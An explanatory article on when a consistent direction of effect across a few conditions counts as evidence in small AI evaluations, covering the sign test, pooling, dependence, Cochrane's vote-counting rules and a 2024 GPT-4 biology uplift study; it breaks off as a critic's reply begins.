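# Consistent direction of effect as evidence in small AI evaluations

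## What it means for an effect to point the same way in every condition

An AI evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of tasks, usually by sampling several answers to each task and scoring them. Many evaluations compare two things, such as an old and a new version of a model, and repeat the comparison in several settings. Sampling costs money and grading takes time, so each setting often gets only a handful of samples, and the difference within any one setting is then too noisy to support a conclusion. Researchers commonly argue from the pattern across settings instead. If the new version did better in all six settings, for example, they conclude that the improvement is real. This kind of argument is three centuries old and is sound under the right assumptions, but those assumptions are hard to meet, and the conclusion is narrower than it tends to look.

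### Six prompts, ten samples each

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model answers coding questions more reliably than the old one. She writes six prompts, runs each one ten times on each version, and counts the correct answers. The numbers below are fictional.

| Prompt | Old version, correct of 10 | New version, correct of 10 | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
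|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | +20 | −22 to +62 |
| B | 7 | 8 | +10 | −28 to +48 |
| C | 3 | 6 | +30 | −12 to +72 |
| D | 4 | 5 | +10 | −33 to +53 |
| E | 2 | 5 | +30 | −10 to +70 |
| F | 6 | 8 | +20 | −19 to +59 |

Each prompt is a *condition*, one setting in which the developer makes the comparison. In other evaluations the conditions are models, tasks or scenarios. The *effect direction* in a condition is the sign of the estimated difference, whatever its size. *Directional consistency* means that the sign is the same in every condition, as it is here, where all six differences are positive.

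The last column shows why she might prefer to talk about signs. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in $n$ answers each, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) is $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)/n + p_2(1-p_2)/n}$, and the *confidence interval* runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If she repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% figure is rough at this sample size. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, repeats a warning from Bowyer and colleagues that the normal approximation behind such formulas works poorly below a few hundred questions. Still, every interval in the table contains zero by a wide margin, so no single prompt's result is convincing on its own.

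*Pooling* means combining the conditions into one estimate with a stated uncertainty. The simplest way to do this here is to average the six differences. The old version got 27 of 60 answers right and the new one 39 of 60, a gain of 20 points, with an interval from 3 to 37. The pooled interval excludes zero, although none of the six separate intervals does, because the chance errors partly cancel. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, pools its results because each cell of its design holds few cases. It combines the cases from an exploratory phase with those from a later held-out phase, keeps its two tasks (determinants and integration by parts) apart, and prints the separate rows beside the pooled ones. The held-out rows are still the cleaner evidence, since the researchers had used the exploratory cases to decide what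 to look for.

The *unit of analysis* is what counts as one independent observation. The interval from 3 to 37 treats the six prompts as fixed and the 120 answers as random, so it reflects only how the result might vary if the developer sampled new answers to the same prompts. For a claim about coding questions in general, the unit is the prompt, and she has six observations however many answers she draws. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes a similar case in which a researcher queries each of several models twenty times and averages the responses. If the question is about models, each model contributes one observation, and counting its twenty responses separately is what statisticians call pseudoreplication. Wang distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question,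 from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated sampling reduces only prediction noise.

### Three claims from one row of plus signs

A reader who sees six plus signs may take away any of the following:

1. There is an effect somewhere: on at least one prompt the new version is truly better.
2. The average effect is positive: over the six prompts together, the new version is better.
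3. The effect is positive everywhere: the new version is truly better on each of the six.

Each claim needs different evidence. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) sets out the first and last claims formally for researchers who compare two algorithms on many datasets. To show an effect in at least one condition, one must reject the *global null hypothesis* that there is no effect in any condition. *Multiple testing* (2026), a text on statistical theory, notes that this is in a sense always easier to reject than any of the individual hypotheses, since it is false if any one of them is false.

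To show that an effect exists in every condition, one must reject "no effect" separately in each. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) gives the rule that the largest of the individual p-values must fall below the chosen threshold. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) In the example, the largest p-value is for prompt D, where the new version got one more answer right, and it is about 0.33 (one-sided). The developer therefore has very little evidence that the new version is better on prompt D, and so very little that it is better on all six, even though all six differences are positive.

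The pooled estimate measures the average effect, and a count of signs can disagree with it. Suppose a change produces one more correct answer out of ten on each of nine prompts, but on a tenth prompt the number of correct answers falls from ten to zero. The effect is positive on nine of the ten prompts, which is significant under a sign test, yet the average effect is slightly negative. If the estimates are positive in every condition, their average must also be positive, but the signs alone don't show how large or how uncertain that average is.

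A sign count is therefore evidence about whether there is an effect in at least one condition. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical studies, similarly distinguish pooling, which estimates the average effect, from a test on the directions, which addresses the question "is there any evidence of an effect?" Dror and colleagues call it statistically invalid to declare one algorithm better on each dataset where it scores higher and then count those datasets. Their objection applies to treating each plus as an established win, not to testing the count as a whole.

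### The sign test

The sign test treats each condition's direction as a coin flip and calculates how unlikely the observed split would be by chance. The calculation is short when every condition points the same way.

1. Record only the sign of the difference in each condition, and set aside any condition where the two versions tie. Call the number that remain $K$.
2. Suppose there is no effect. Then the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable, and each remaining difference is as likely to be positive as negative.
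3. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so that the sign in one carries no information about the sign in another. The probability that all $K$ come out positive is then $\frac{1}{2}$ multiplied by itself $K$ times, or $2^{-K}$.
4. If a row of minus signs would have impressed the researcher just as much, add its probability too. The two-sided p-value is $2 \times 2^{-K}$.

| Conditions, all positive ($K$) | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
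|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

When the effect points the same way in every condition, at least six conditions are needed for a two-sided p-value below the conventional 0.05. An evaluation with three models, or four prompts, therefore cannot reach that threshold from direction alone. Five conditions are enough only for a one-sided test, which is legitimate only if the researcher committed to the direction before seeing the data. If one condition points the other way, at least nine are needed, since seven out of eight gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07 and eight out of nine gives 0.04.

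Ties deserve more care than they usually get. When both versions are right half the time, ten samples apiece produce a tie in about 18% of conditions. A researcher who writes "no worse on any prompt" is counting ties as successes, and the chance of six such results with no effect at all is about 0.04, against about 0.005 for six strict improvements. (The 0.016 in the table is the chance of six plus signs given that none of the six prompts tied.)

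The same arithmetic shows when a unanimous row supports the claim that several effects are real, rather than just one. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, study claims that at least $r$ of $K$ effects are real, and describe a method by Benjamini and Heller that discards the $r-1$ smallest p-values and tests the rest. A similar argument works with signs alone. Suppose only $r-1$ of the effects are real. At best these give a plus every time, and the other $K-r+1$ conditions are still coin flips, so the chance of a unanimous row is at most $2^{-(K-r+1)}$. For six conditions, this is 0.031 when $r=2$ and 0.063 when $r=3$. At the one-sided 0.05 level, six plus signs therefore support the claim that at least two effects are real, and ten support at least six. For the claim that all $K$ effects are real, the bound is one half however many conditions there are,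 because the claim is false if even one effect isn't real, and that condition still has an even chance of a plus.

Wang and Owen point out that an ordinary pooled analysis would typically reject "no effect" if just one study is very significant. One advantage of a sign test is that it cannot do this, since a very strong result on one prompt still counts as a single plus.

### Arbuthnot's christenings

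The earliest well-known argument of this form is in John Arbuthnot's *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710). Arbuthnot collected the numbers of boys and girls christened in London each year from 1629 to 1710, and boys outnumbered girls in all 82 years. If boys and girls had been equally likely to be the majority each year, the chance of a boy majority in all 82 years would have been $(\frac{1}{2})^{82}$, or about 1 in $4.8 \times 10^{24}$. Arbuthnot concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs". He thought that more men than women died in the dangerous work of finding food, and that a provident Creator supplied extra boys to make up the loss.

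The calculation is correct and establishes that boys were likelier than girls in the christening records, but it does not explain why. Nicolas Bernoulli and Willem 's Gravesande argued about the reason by letter in 1712, in *Correspondence of N. Bernoulli with W. 's Gravesande Regarding Divine Providence*. Bernoulli averaged the yearly ratios and got 7,237 boys to 6,763 girls, or 51.7% boys. He showed that ordinary chance at those fixed odds would keep the yearly figures about as close to the average as they had stayed, with no special intervention. 's Gravesande answered that blind chance would have made the odds equal, so the unequal odds were themselves the sign of a designer. They agreed on the count, and Bernoulli wrote in December that everyone would conclude from it that a boy was the easier birth in London. They disagreed about the cause, and the 82 plus signs did not favor either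 explanation.

The same data show two further limits of counting signs. First, perfect consistency doesn't imply a large effect. With Bernoulli's odds and the numbers of births in Arbuthnot's table, a run of 82 boy-heavy years has a probability of roughly nine in ten, even though the odds differ from an even split by less than two percentage points, because each year's sample runs to thousands. Second, identical signs can hide *heterogeneity*, which is variation in the true effect from one condition to another. *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio* discusses fluctuations in the London ratio beyond what chance would produce, with epidemics and errors in the records as possible causes.

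### Why evaluators skip the pooled estimate

Researchers who stop at the count of directions usually have reasons, and some are good ones.

The conditions may use different scales, such as a pass rate, a completion time and a rating from one to ten, which leaves no obvious number to average. McKenzie and Brennan list differing effect measures among the common obstacles to pooling, along with reports that omit the uncertainty of each result. Differing scales are less of an obstacle when the researcher has the raw data. Wang proposes dividing each difference by its standard error to get a unit-free z-score, checking the scores for consistency, and then combining them as $\bar z = \sum_i w_i z_i / \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, where $w_i$ is the weight given to evaluation $i$. With equal weights, the six prompts above give a combined score of 2.4, or a two-sided p of about 0.02. This score does not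 measure the size of the effect in any unit a reader would care about.

When samples are small, per-condition tests give a mix of significant and non-significant results, and the direction of the effect can look more reliable. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) make this argument explicitly in *AgentFairBench*, which tests whether language-model agents treat people differently according to the race and gender their names suggest. They call the direction of their finding more robust than its p-values. This fairly describes noisy data, but small samples are also the usual reason to pool results across conditions. Small samples make the direction noisy too, so a real but modest effect will often fail to point the same way in every condition.

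People also compare the direction of effects because it is quick. Someone trying out a dozen prompts in an afternoon wants to know what to look at next, and fitting a formal model seems like too much work for that. For open-ended exploration, Lin advises reporting results descriptively, with confidence intervals and without claims of significance. Such a report can include the sign of the effect in each condition, as long as nobody later treats the pattern as a confirmed result.

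The last reason to use the sign test is distrust of a pooled model's assumptions. Such a model may assume that errors are normally distributed or that the effect is equal across conditions, and a researcher may believe neither. McKenzie and Brennan themselves caution that an average can mislead when some effects are beneficial and others harmful. The sign test requires far fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but it does require independence, which is often the least plausible assumption in AI evaluations.

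### Three ways the coin-flip argument fails

A *systematic error* pushes results in the same direction every time and does not shrink with more data. Suppose the developer scores answers with an *LLM judge*, a language model used as a grader, and the judge favours long answers. If the new version simply writes longer answers, it will tend to win on every prompt, and adding prompts will only add more plus signs. Arbuthnot's table could have had the same problem, because it recorded christenings, not births. If London families were slightly more likely to christen sons than daughters, that alone could have produced the same result in all 82 years.

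*Dependence between conditions* means that several conditions share chance errors, so their directions tend to agree even when there is no effect. Six comparisons against one shared control group all come out positive by chance about one time in seven, while six independent comparisons do so one time in 64. *AgentFairBench* accounts for this dependence in its hiring results. It gave four models matched job applications under names from six race-and-gender groups, and split the application profiles into two halves, which made eight combinations of model and half. Names coded as white and male scored lowest in seven of the eight. With six groups, the chance of coming last is one in six, and treating the eight results as independent gives p = 0.00002. The researchers rejected that figure because all four models had seen the same profiles and names. They instead counted the two halves of the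 profile set as the independent units. White-male-coded names came last in both, which gives p = $\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{6}$, or 0.028, more than a thousand times larger. Even this somewhat overstates the evidence, since each group had only five names and an oddity of those names could affect both halves.

The third danger is selection after the fact. A developer who tries twenty prompts and reports only the six that improved will show a consistent direction whether or not the effect is real. Choosing the outcome after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that picking the lowest of six groups after seeing the scores does not control the error rate. If any of the six groups would have counted as a finding by coming last in both halves, the probability of a finding by chance is six times 0.028, or about one in six.

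The remedy is to write the predictions down first and test them on fresh data. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines how language models that label texts fall back on memorised facts where the text gives no evidence. It specified 30 predictions in advance, including ten of no effect, and tested them on held-out groups of cases. Twenty-nine held up after a correction for the number of tests. The exception, an effect of recognisable names in GPT-5.6 Luna, had an estimate of +0.152 and a corrected p-value of 0.14. The paper lists this effect as unconfirmed, although it pointed in the predicted direction and counting signs alone would have made it a success.

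## Medicine's rule for counting directions, and the dispute over it

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. A systematic review tries to draw one conclusion from the studies of a treatment, which are often small and individually unconvincing but mostly agree on direction. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews, has the most developed official rule for this situation, in McKenzie and Brennan's chapter of its handbook. The rule lets reviewers count directions only when they lack the data for a better method.

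### What reviewers may do when they cannot pool

In medicine, pooling is called *meta-analysis*. It is usually an average of the studies' results, weighted towards the more precise studies. McKenzie and Brennan prefer it wherever the data allow. They accept three substitutes, which need less data and answer narrower questions, and they reject one common method.

| Method | Standing | Question it answers | Data it needs from each study |
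|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Preferred | What is the average effect, and how precisely do we know it? | Estimate and its variance |
| Summarising estimates | Acceptable | What is the range and distribution of the observed effects? | Estimate |
| Combining P values | Acceptable | Is there an effect in at least one study? | Exact P value and direction |
| Counting directions | Acceptable | Is there any evidence of an effect? | Direction |
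| Counting significant results | Unacceptable | None reliably | Direction, and whether P fell below a threshold |

Medians and ranges show how large the effects are but do not account for the size of the studies. Combined P values and counts of directions do not show how large the effects are. McKenzie and Brennan still think all three methods may be better than describing the studies one by one, because a narrative can give some findings undue prominence, and readers who get no synthesis tend to make up their own.

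They also point out that reviewers often count votes without noticing, by writing phrases such as "most studies found". AI researchers do the same when they report an effect "in five of six models". The Cochrane rule would require them to name the method and state its limitations.

### One invented review, analysed several ways

McKenzie and Brennan illustrate the methods with a fabricated review of 15 randomised trials. The trials compare midwife-led care with other care for pregnant women, and the outcome is satisfaction. McKenzie and Brennan present the same trials in several versions, each with poorer reporting than the last.

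In one version, the reviewers have an estimate from every trial but lack variances for most of them. They express each estimate as an odds ratio, the odds of being satisfied under midwife-led care divided by the odds under other care, so values above 1 favour midwife-led care. The median is 1.32, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 1.02 to 1.53.

In the next version they have P values and directions for 13 trials, and combine them by a method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

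1. Convert each two-sided P value to a one-sided one. If the trial favours midwives, halve it. If not, halve it and subtract the result from 1.
2. Compute $X^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln P_i$ over the $k$ trials. Small P values have large negative logarithms, so they make $X^2$ large.
3. Compare $X^2$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, which it follows if no trial has an effect.

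Here $X^2$ is 82.3 on 26 degrees of freedom, which gives P < 0.001. This supports only the conclusion that midwife-led care helped in at least one trial. Two trials with very small P values contribute more than a third of $X^2$.

When the reviewers keep only the three trials at low risk of bias, P rises to 0.314. In their example write-up, McKenzie and Brennan describe this as suggesting no effect in any of the trials. That is hard to reconcile with their warning, a few pages earlier, against treating a failure to reject the null hypothesis in a few small studies as evidence of no effect.

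In the poorest version the reviewers have little more than directions, and for three trials not even that. Of the remaining 12 trials, 10 favour midwife-led care. If there were no effect anywhere, each of the $2^{12} = 4096$ possible patterns of plus and minus would be equally likely. One pattern has no minus signs, 12 have exactly one and 66 have exactly two, so the chance of ten or more plus signs is

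$$\frac{1 + 12 + 66}{4096} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 0.019.$$

Doubling this probability to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives P = 0.039. The share of favourable trials is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%.

The three missing trials could have changed the result. In this version of the data, they were reported only as not significant, with no direction given. The fuller versions show that two of the three favoured midwives, which would make the count 12 of 15 (P = 0.035). If all three had gone the other way, the count would have been 10 of 15 (P = 0.30). Authors are probably more likely to leave out the direction when the result is unimpressive, so dropping such studies can make the effect look more consistent than it is.

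The chapter also contains enough data to compare a count with a meta-analysis. One table lists odds ratios with confidence intervals for the 12 trials that measured women's own satisfaction with labour and birth. Nine of the 12 favour midwife-led care, which is weak evidence by the sign test (P = 0.15). A standard random-effects average, which allows the true effect to vary between trials, gives an odds ratio of about 1.27, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.48 (P = 0.002). The results differ because the sign test counts every trial equally, while the average gives more weight to precise trials. The three most precise trials all favour midwife-led care, and the three unfavourable trials are all fairly imprecise.

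Neither result accounts for bias. The three trials rated at low risk of bias in this table average about 1.04, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.31. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from weaknesses in the other trials.

### Why counting significant results fails

McKenzie and Brennan reject the method of counting each study as a success if it found a statistically significant benefit, then checking whether most studies were successes. In the invented review, only four of the 15 trials found a significant benefit, so a reviewer using this method would conclude that midwife-led care made no difference, even though most of the trials, and the average, point to a benefit.

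The mistake is to treat a non-significant result as a vote for no effect, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Two studies with identical estimates can even get different votes if only the larger one reaches significance.

Adding studies makes this worse. Suppose a treatment works equally well everywhere, and each study has a 30% chance of a significant result. The chance that more than half are significant is 16% with five studies, 8% with 11 and 2% with 25. As the number of studies grows, the share with significant results approaches 30%, so a majority vote becomes almost certain to miss the effect. McKenzie and Brennan cite Hedges and Vevea, who showed in 1998 that the method's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) tends to zero as studies are added, except when the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. Viechtbauer (2016), in slides for a talk on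 meta-analysis, credits the same point to Hedges and Olkin (1985).

A study with only a 30% chance of reaching significance still has about a 92% chance of finding an effect in the right direction. A sign test on 11 such studies would detect the effect about 80% of the time, and that chance approaches 100% as more studies are added.

### One vote per study

McKenzie and Brennan require each study, or other independent unit, to contribute only one result in all of the acceptable methods. The trials in their example reported 32 satisfaction outcomes in total, with one to 11 per trial. If the reviewers had counted all 32, a trial with 11 questionnaires would have had 11 votes, even though the same women filled them all in.

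The reviewers instead fixed an order of preference in their protocol. They used a global measure of satisfaction if there was one, otherwise satisfaction with care, then sense of control, and so on. They broke ties by choosing the better-validated questionnaire. Similarly, an AI evaluator who scores the same answers for accuracy, helpfulness and style can count only one direction per task, so she should choose the measure before she sees the scores.

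The choice of rule can change the conclusion. One group of reviewers tried several rules on 436 results from 40 articles about mothers' diets in pregnancy and their children's neurocognitive development. For cognitive development, they first counted every result separately, then counted each article once, assigning it a direction only if more than a set share of its results agreed. The last column adds an approximate sign test, calculated from the reviewers' percentages.

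| Counting rule | Better with higher exposure | Better with lower exposure | Neither | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result votes (156 results) | 51% | 31% | 18% | below 0.01 |
| One vote per article, threshold 50% (21 articles) | 57% | 23% | 20% | 0.14 |
| One vote per article, threshold 70% (21 articles) | 43% | 14% | 43% | 0.15 |

The reviewers pointed out that at a 50% threshold a reader might well conclude in favour of higher exposure, while at 70% as many articles are undecided as favour it. The threshold has little effect on the sign test, which drops the undecided articles. The test's result changes a great deal when it counts 156 results instead of 21 articles, because it then treats results from the same article as independent.

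*Effect direction plots* use a threshold of this kind. Each plot has a row for each study and a column for each type of outcome. The arrow in each cell points up for benefit, down for harm or sideways for mixed findings, and its size shows the size of the study. McKenzie and Brennan advised against one version of the plot because its algorithm mixed direction with statistical significance. Hilton Boon and Thomson removed significance from the algorithm in *The effect direction plot revisited* (2020). In their version, an arrow points up or down if at least 70% of a study's outcomes of that type have the same direction, and sideways otherwise.

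They tried the new plot on studies of warmth and energy-efficiency improvements to housing, and added a sign test for each type of outcome. Housing conditions improved in nine studies and were unclear in one, which gives P = 0.004. For general health, five arrows pointed up, one down and one sideways. For respiratory health, five pointed up, one down and four sideways. Both health outcomes give P = 0.22 because the test ignores sideways arrows, although the respiratory findings are plainly more mixed.

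Hilton Boon and Thomson describe a more extreme hypothetical case, in which 11 of 20 studies are mixed, eight are positive and one is negative. The sign test on the remaining nine gives P = 0.039, as in the midwife example, even though more than half of the studies had no clear direction. The plot shows all 20 studies, and an evaluator can likewise show every condition by printing the ties and mixed conditions beside the count.

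### Nikolakopoulos's objection

The same year, Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, argued that reviewers should not apply the sign test to studies in this way at all. The test uses the binomial distribution, which describes repeated flips of one coin. Studies differ in size and in their true effects, so each is a different coin. If study $i$ measures a true effect of $\delta_i$ standard deviations in $N_i$ people, its chance of a positive estimate is

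$$\pi_i = \Phi\left(\sqrt{N_i}\,\delta_i\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, this chance is 74% with ten people and 98% with 100.

The number of heads from independent coins with unequal odds follows a *Poisson-binomial distribution*. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a survey of its properties, includes Darroch's theorem that the most likely count is within one of the mean, which is the sum of the individual probabilities $\pi_i$. The count of positive studies therefore depends on how likely each study was to come out positive, and it can be very different from the number of studies in which the treatment truly helps.

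Nikolakopoulos reworks the midwife example to show how much the number of positive estimates can differ from the number of positive true effects. In one row of his results, the treatment helps in 10 of 12 studies, but so weakly that each has only a 55% chance of a positive estimate. In the other two studies it does harm, clearly enough that each has only a 5% chance. The expected number of positive estimates is $10 \times 0.55 + 2 \times 0.05 = 5.6$, less than half of 12. The sign test rejects in the positive direction if ten or more estimates are positive, which happens with probability 0.005, and in the negative direction if two or fewer are, which happens with probability 0.025. The test is therefore five times as likely to reject in the negative direction as in the positive, although most of the true effects are positive.

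The 95% confidence interval for the proportion of favourable effects is also unreliable. In 10,000 simulations of this row, it contained the true value, 83%, only about 12% of the time.

This is a serious problem for one reading of the test, but not for the test itself. If there is no effect in any study, every $\delta_i$ is zero and every $\pi_i$ is one half, whatever the sample sizes. The coins are then identical, so the binomial distribution is exactly right, as Nikolakopoulos notes. The P value of 0.039 in the midwife example is therefore a valid measure of evidence against "no effect in any study", provided the studies are independent.

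Ten positive estimates out of 12 are evidence that at least one true effect is positive. If none were, each study would have at most an even chance of a positive estimate, and ten or more of the 12 estimates would be positive at most 1.9% of the time. By the same reasoning, a rejection in the negative direction is evidence that at least one true effect is negative. In Nikolakopoulos's row that conclusion would be correct, because two true effects are negative, but it would be wrong to conclude that most are.

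A reviewer also probably wouldn't want a positive verdict in this case. If every study had 100 participants, the ten benefits would be about 0.013 standard deviations each and the two harms about 0.16, so the average effect would be slightly negative. A meta-analysis would lean the same way as the sign test. If the benefits and harms were equal in size, the two harmful studies would need to be about 170 times as large as the others to give the same probabilities. Nikolakopoulos calls his scenarios "clearly extreme" and concedes that one could ask what the average effect is in them and whether anyone would want to find it.

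The count does not, however, estimate how often a treatment works. McKenzie and Brennan describe the sign test as testing whether "the true proportion of effects favouring the intervention" is 0.5. But if the treatment has no effect in any study, that proportion is zero. The 0.5 is the proportion of estimates that should be positive by chance. Similarly, the interval from 55% to 95% is a reasonable range for the average chance that a study like these produces a positive estimate, not for the share of settings in which midwife-led care helps.

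An AI evaluator makes this mistake by finding an improvement on 10 of 12 tasks and reporting that the new model is better on 83% of tasks. With more samples per task, some of the ten results might turn negative, and either of the other two might turn positive.

Nikolakopoulos also makes a fair point about the sign test's low power. In his row, the test rejects in either direction about 3% of the time, compared with 3.9% when there is no effect at all. A non-significant sign test is therefore very weak evidence of no effect, especially if the effects might differ in direction.

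He suggests that reviewers who have only directions should show them in a plot and not make claims about significance. Hilton Boon and Thomson acknowledge his objection and advise against calling a pattern of directions "statistically significant", but they think the test is useful as a check on overconfidence. That seems right, because a P value of 0.22 shows that five studies out of six is weaker evidence than it looks.

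### Which reasons are open to someone with the raw data

McKenzie and Brennan wrote their rule for people who work from other researchers' publications. They list four legitimate reasons for not doing a meta-analysis, and most do not apply to an evaluator who ran the experiment herself.

*Limited evidence* means there is no study or only one, so there is nothing to count either. *Incomplete reporting* is the usual reason for counting directions in medicine, but she has every answer and every score. It could apply if she were compiling other developers' published results, which may lack sample sizes or error bars. *Different effect measures* are rarely a problem, since with raw data she can usually convert the results to a common measure, as McKenzie and Brennan suggest, or to unit-free scores such as Wang's. *Bias* does apply, for instance if she suspects that her LLM judge is biased toward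 the new model's style. But McKenzie and Brennan note that concerns about bias apply to the substitutes as well, and when those concerns are major, they recommend reporting the individual results in a structured table without a synthesis.

Evaluators are most likely to justify counting directions by saying that their models or tasks are too different to average. McKenzie and Brennan do not accept this reason on its own, because the same argument counts equally against the alternatives to averaging. If two tasks are too different for their effects to be averaged, it is unclear why an evaluator should add up their plus signs.

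Some teachers and reviewers take the opposite view, that differences among studies can justify counting directions. In a university lecture, *Vote Counting, The Sign Test, Power, Publication Bias, and Outliers*, Coryn and Hobson (2013) call the sign test valid when studies are too diverse for a pooled effect to be meaningful but their questions are similar enough for the direction to mean something. *The absence of data on driving under the influence of alcohol*, a review of alcohol policies and road safety, cites variation in populations, interventions, outcomes and study designs as its reason for counting directions. Coryn and Hobson's position is coherent when the results have no common scale. It is weaker when every result is a pass rate, because the developer could then report the average effect and how much it varies across tasks.

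Even when an average could mislead because the effects run in both directions, McKenzie and Brennan suggest trying to explain the variation or giving a prediction interval, which is a range for the true effect in an individual study. An evaluator whose results all point the same way has little basis for objecting that an average would mislead in this way, because her data show no sign of harmful effects that it could hide.

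Having few conditions is not a good reason to count directions either. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies*, which covers ways to sustain programmes that prevent chronic disease, counted directions because it had too few studies to estimate the variation between them reliably. *Effects of β‐hydroxy β‐methylbutyrate (HMB) supplementation on muscle mass*, which covers a dietary supplement for cancer patients, counted directions but left out the sign test because it would have had too little power. Having few studies makes a meta-analysis difficult, but it weakens the sign test at least as much, and leaving out the test only removes the warning that the directions could agree by chance.

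Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, rank a reported effect size as the most useful information a study can provide, followed by raw data or statistics from which an effect size can be computed, and then by the direction of the effect alone. They recommend using vote counting alone only when no study allows an effect size to be computed. When only some studies do, they combine the effect sizes and the directions into one estimate. An evaluator with her own transcripts and scores can compute an effect size for every condition, so by this standard she should not rely on the count alone.

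For evaluators who distrust averages, machine learning has long had a method between averaging and counting directions. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two classifiers over many datasets. The test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. A large difference therefore counts for more than a small one, but an enormous one counts for only slightly more than a large one. The differences must be on comparable scales, and the test assumes that they would be symmetric around zero if there were no effect.

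When all the differences are positive, the signed-ranks test gives the same P value as the sign test, because only one of the $2^K$ possible patterns of signs is that extreme. The two tests differ when some of the differences are negative. With seven positive differences out of eight, the sign test gives a two-sided P value of 0.07 whatever their sizes. The signed-ranks test gives 0.016 if the negative difference is the smallest of the eight, and 0.20 if it is the largest.

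## The 2024 GPT-4 biology study and the coin-flip argument

Cochrane's rule is to count each study once, however many outcomes it measured. A 2024 evaluation of GPT-4 led to a public argument over this point because a critic treated its five tasks as independent results, although the same people had done all five. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the study is no guide to what current models can do. But evaluators can still easily make the same statistical mistake, because they often repeat a comparison across tasks with the same participants or across conditions with the same baseline.

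### A hundred participants, fifty comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats. OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, it randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 had the standard version, which refused some of those questions.

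Every participant did the same five tasks in random order. Graders who did not know which answers involved GPT-4 scored each one from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant found it. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons between people with GPT-4 and people without.

Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. The other three metrics showed no clear trend. OpenAI compared the groups with one-sided t-tests, which divide the difference between two means by its standard error. In a one-sided test, only a difference in the expected direction counts as evidence. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides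 "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

OpenAI also counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If five of the 50 experts were going to reach 8 regardless of group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

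### What the Bonferroni correction does

A researcher who runs many tests will probably get a significant result somewhere by chance. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, gives the standard example: with 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 0.64. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. If each of $M$ tests has a false-alarm probability of $\alpha/M$, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most

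$$M \times \frac{\alpha}{M} = \alpha.$$

This bound holds regardless of how the tests are correlated, but the correction makes real effects harder to detect, and much harder in small groups. In describing its tests, OpenAI does not say how many comparisons it corrected for. The threshold would be 0.001 if it corrected for all 50 and 0.005 if it corrected only for the ten accuracy comparisons. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores on a task by half the standard deviation of individual participants' scores. With 25 people per group, an uncorrected one-sided test would detect this effect about 54% of the time. Correcting for ten tests reduces that to 19%, and correcting for 50 reduces it to 8%.

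Statisticians disagree about when this trade-off is worthwhile. Perneger objects that the Bonferroni correction addresses the hypothesis that no effect exists anywhere, which researchers rarely care about, and that it makes how one finding is interpreted depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) opposes routine corrections because they reduce false alarms only by increasing missed effects. VanderWeele and Mathur (2018), in *Some Desirable Properties of the Bonferroni Correction*, partly defend the method. They accept that it is conservative and that more powerful methods protect equally well against a false alarm when no effect exists, but still see some reasons to report results by its standard.

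Perneger's first objection does not fully apply here, because OpenAI wanted the evaluation to serve as a "tripwire", an early warning that a model might be dangerous. Help with a single difficult stage could matter even if the model were useless at the other four, so it is reasonable to ask whether there is an effect at any stage. But the headline was about accuracy in general, and a different test would have been better for that.

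### Marcus's reply

In his newsletter, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, gave two statistical arguments that OpenAI had misanalysed its data and so understated the risk.

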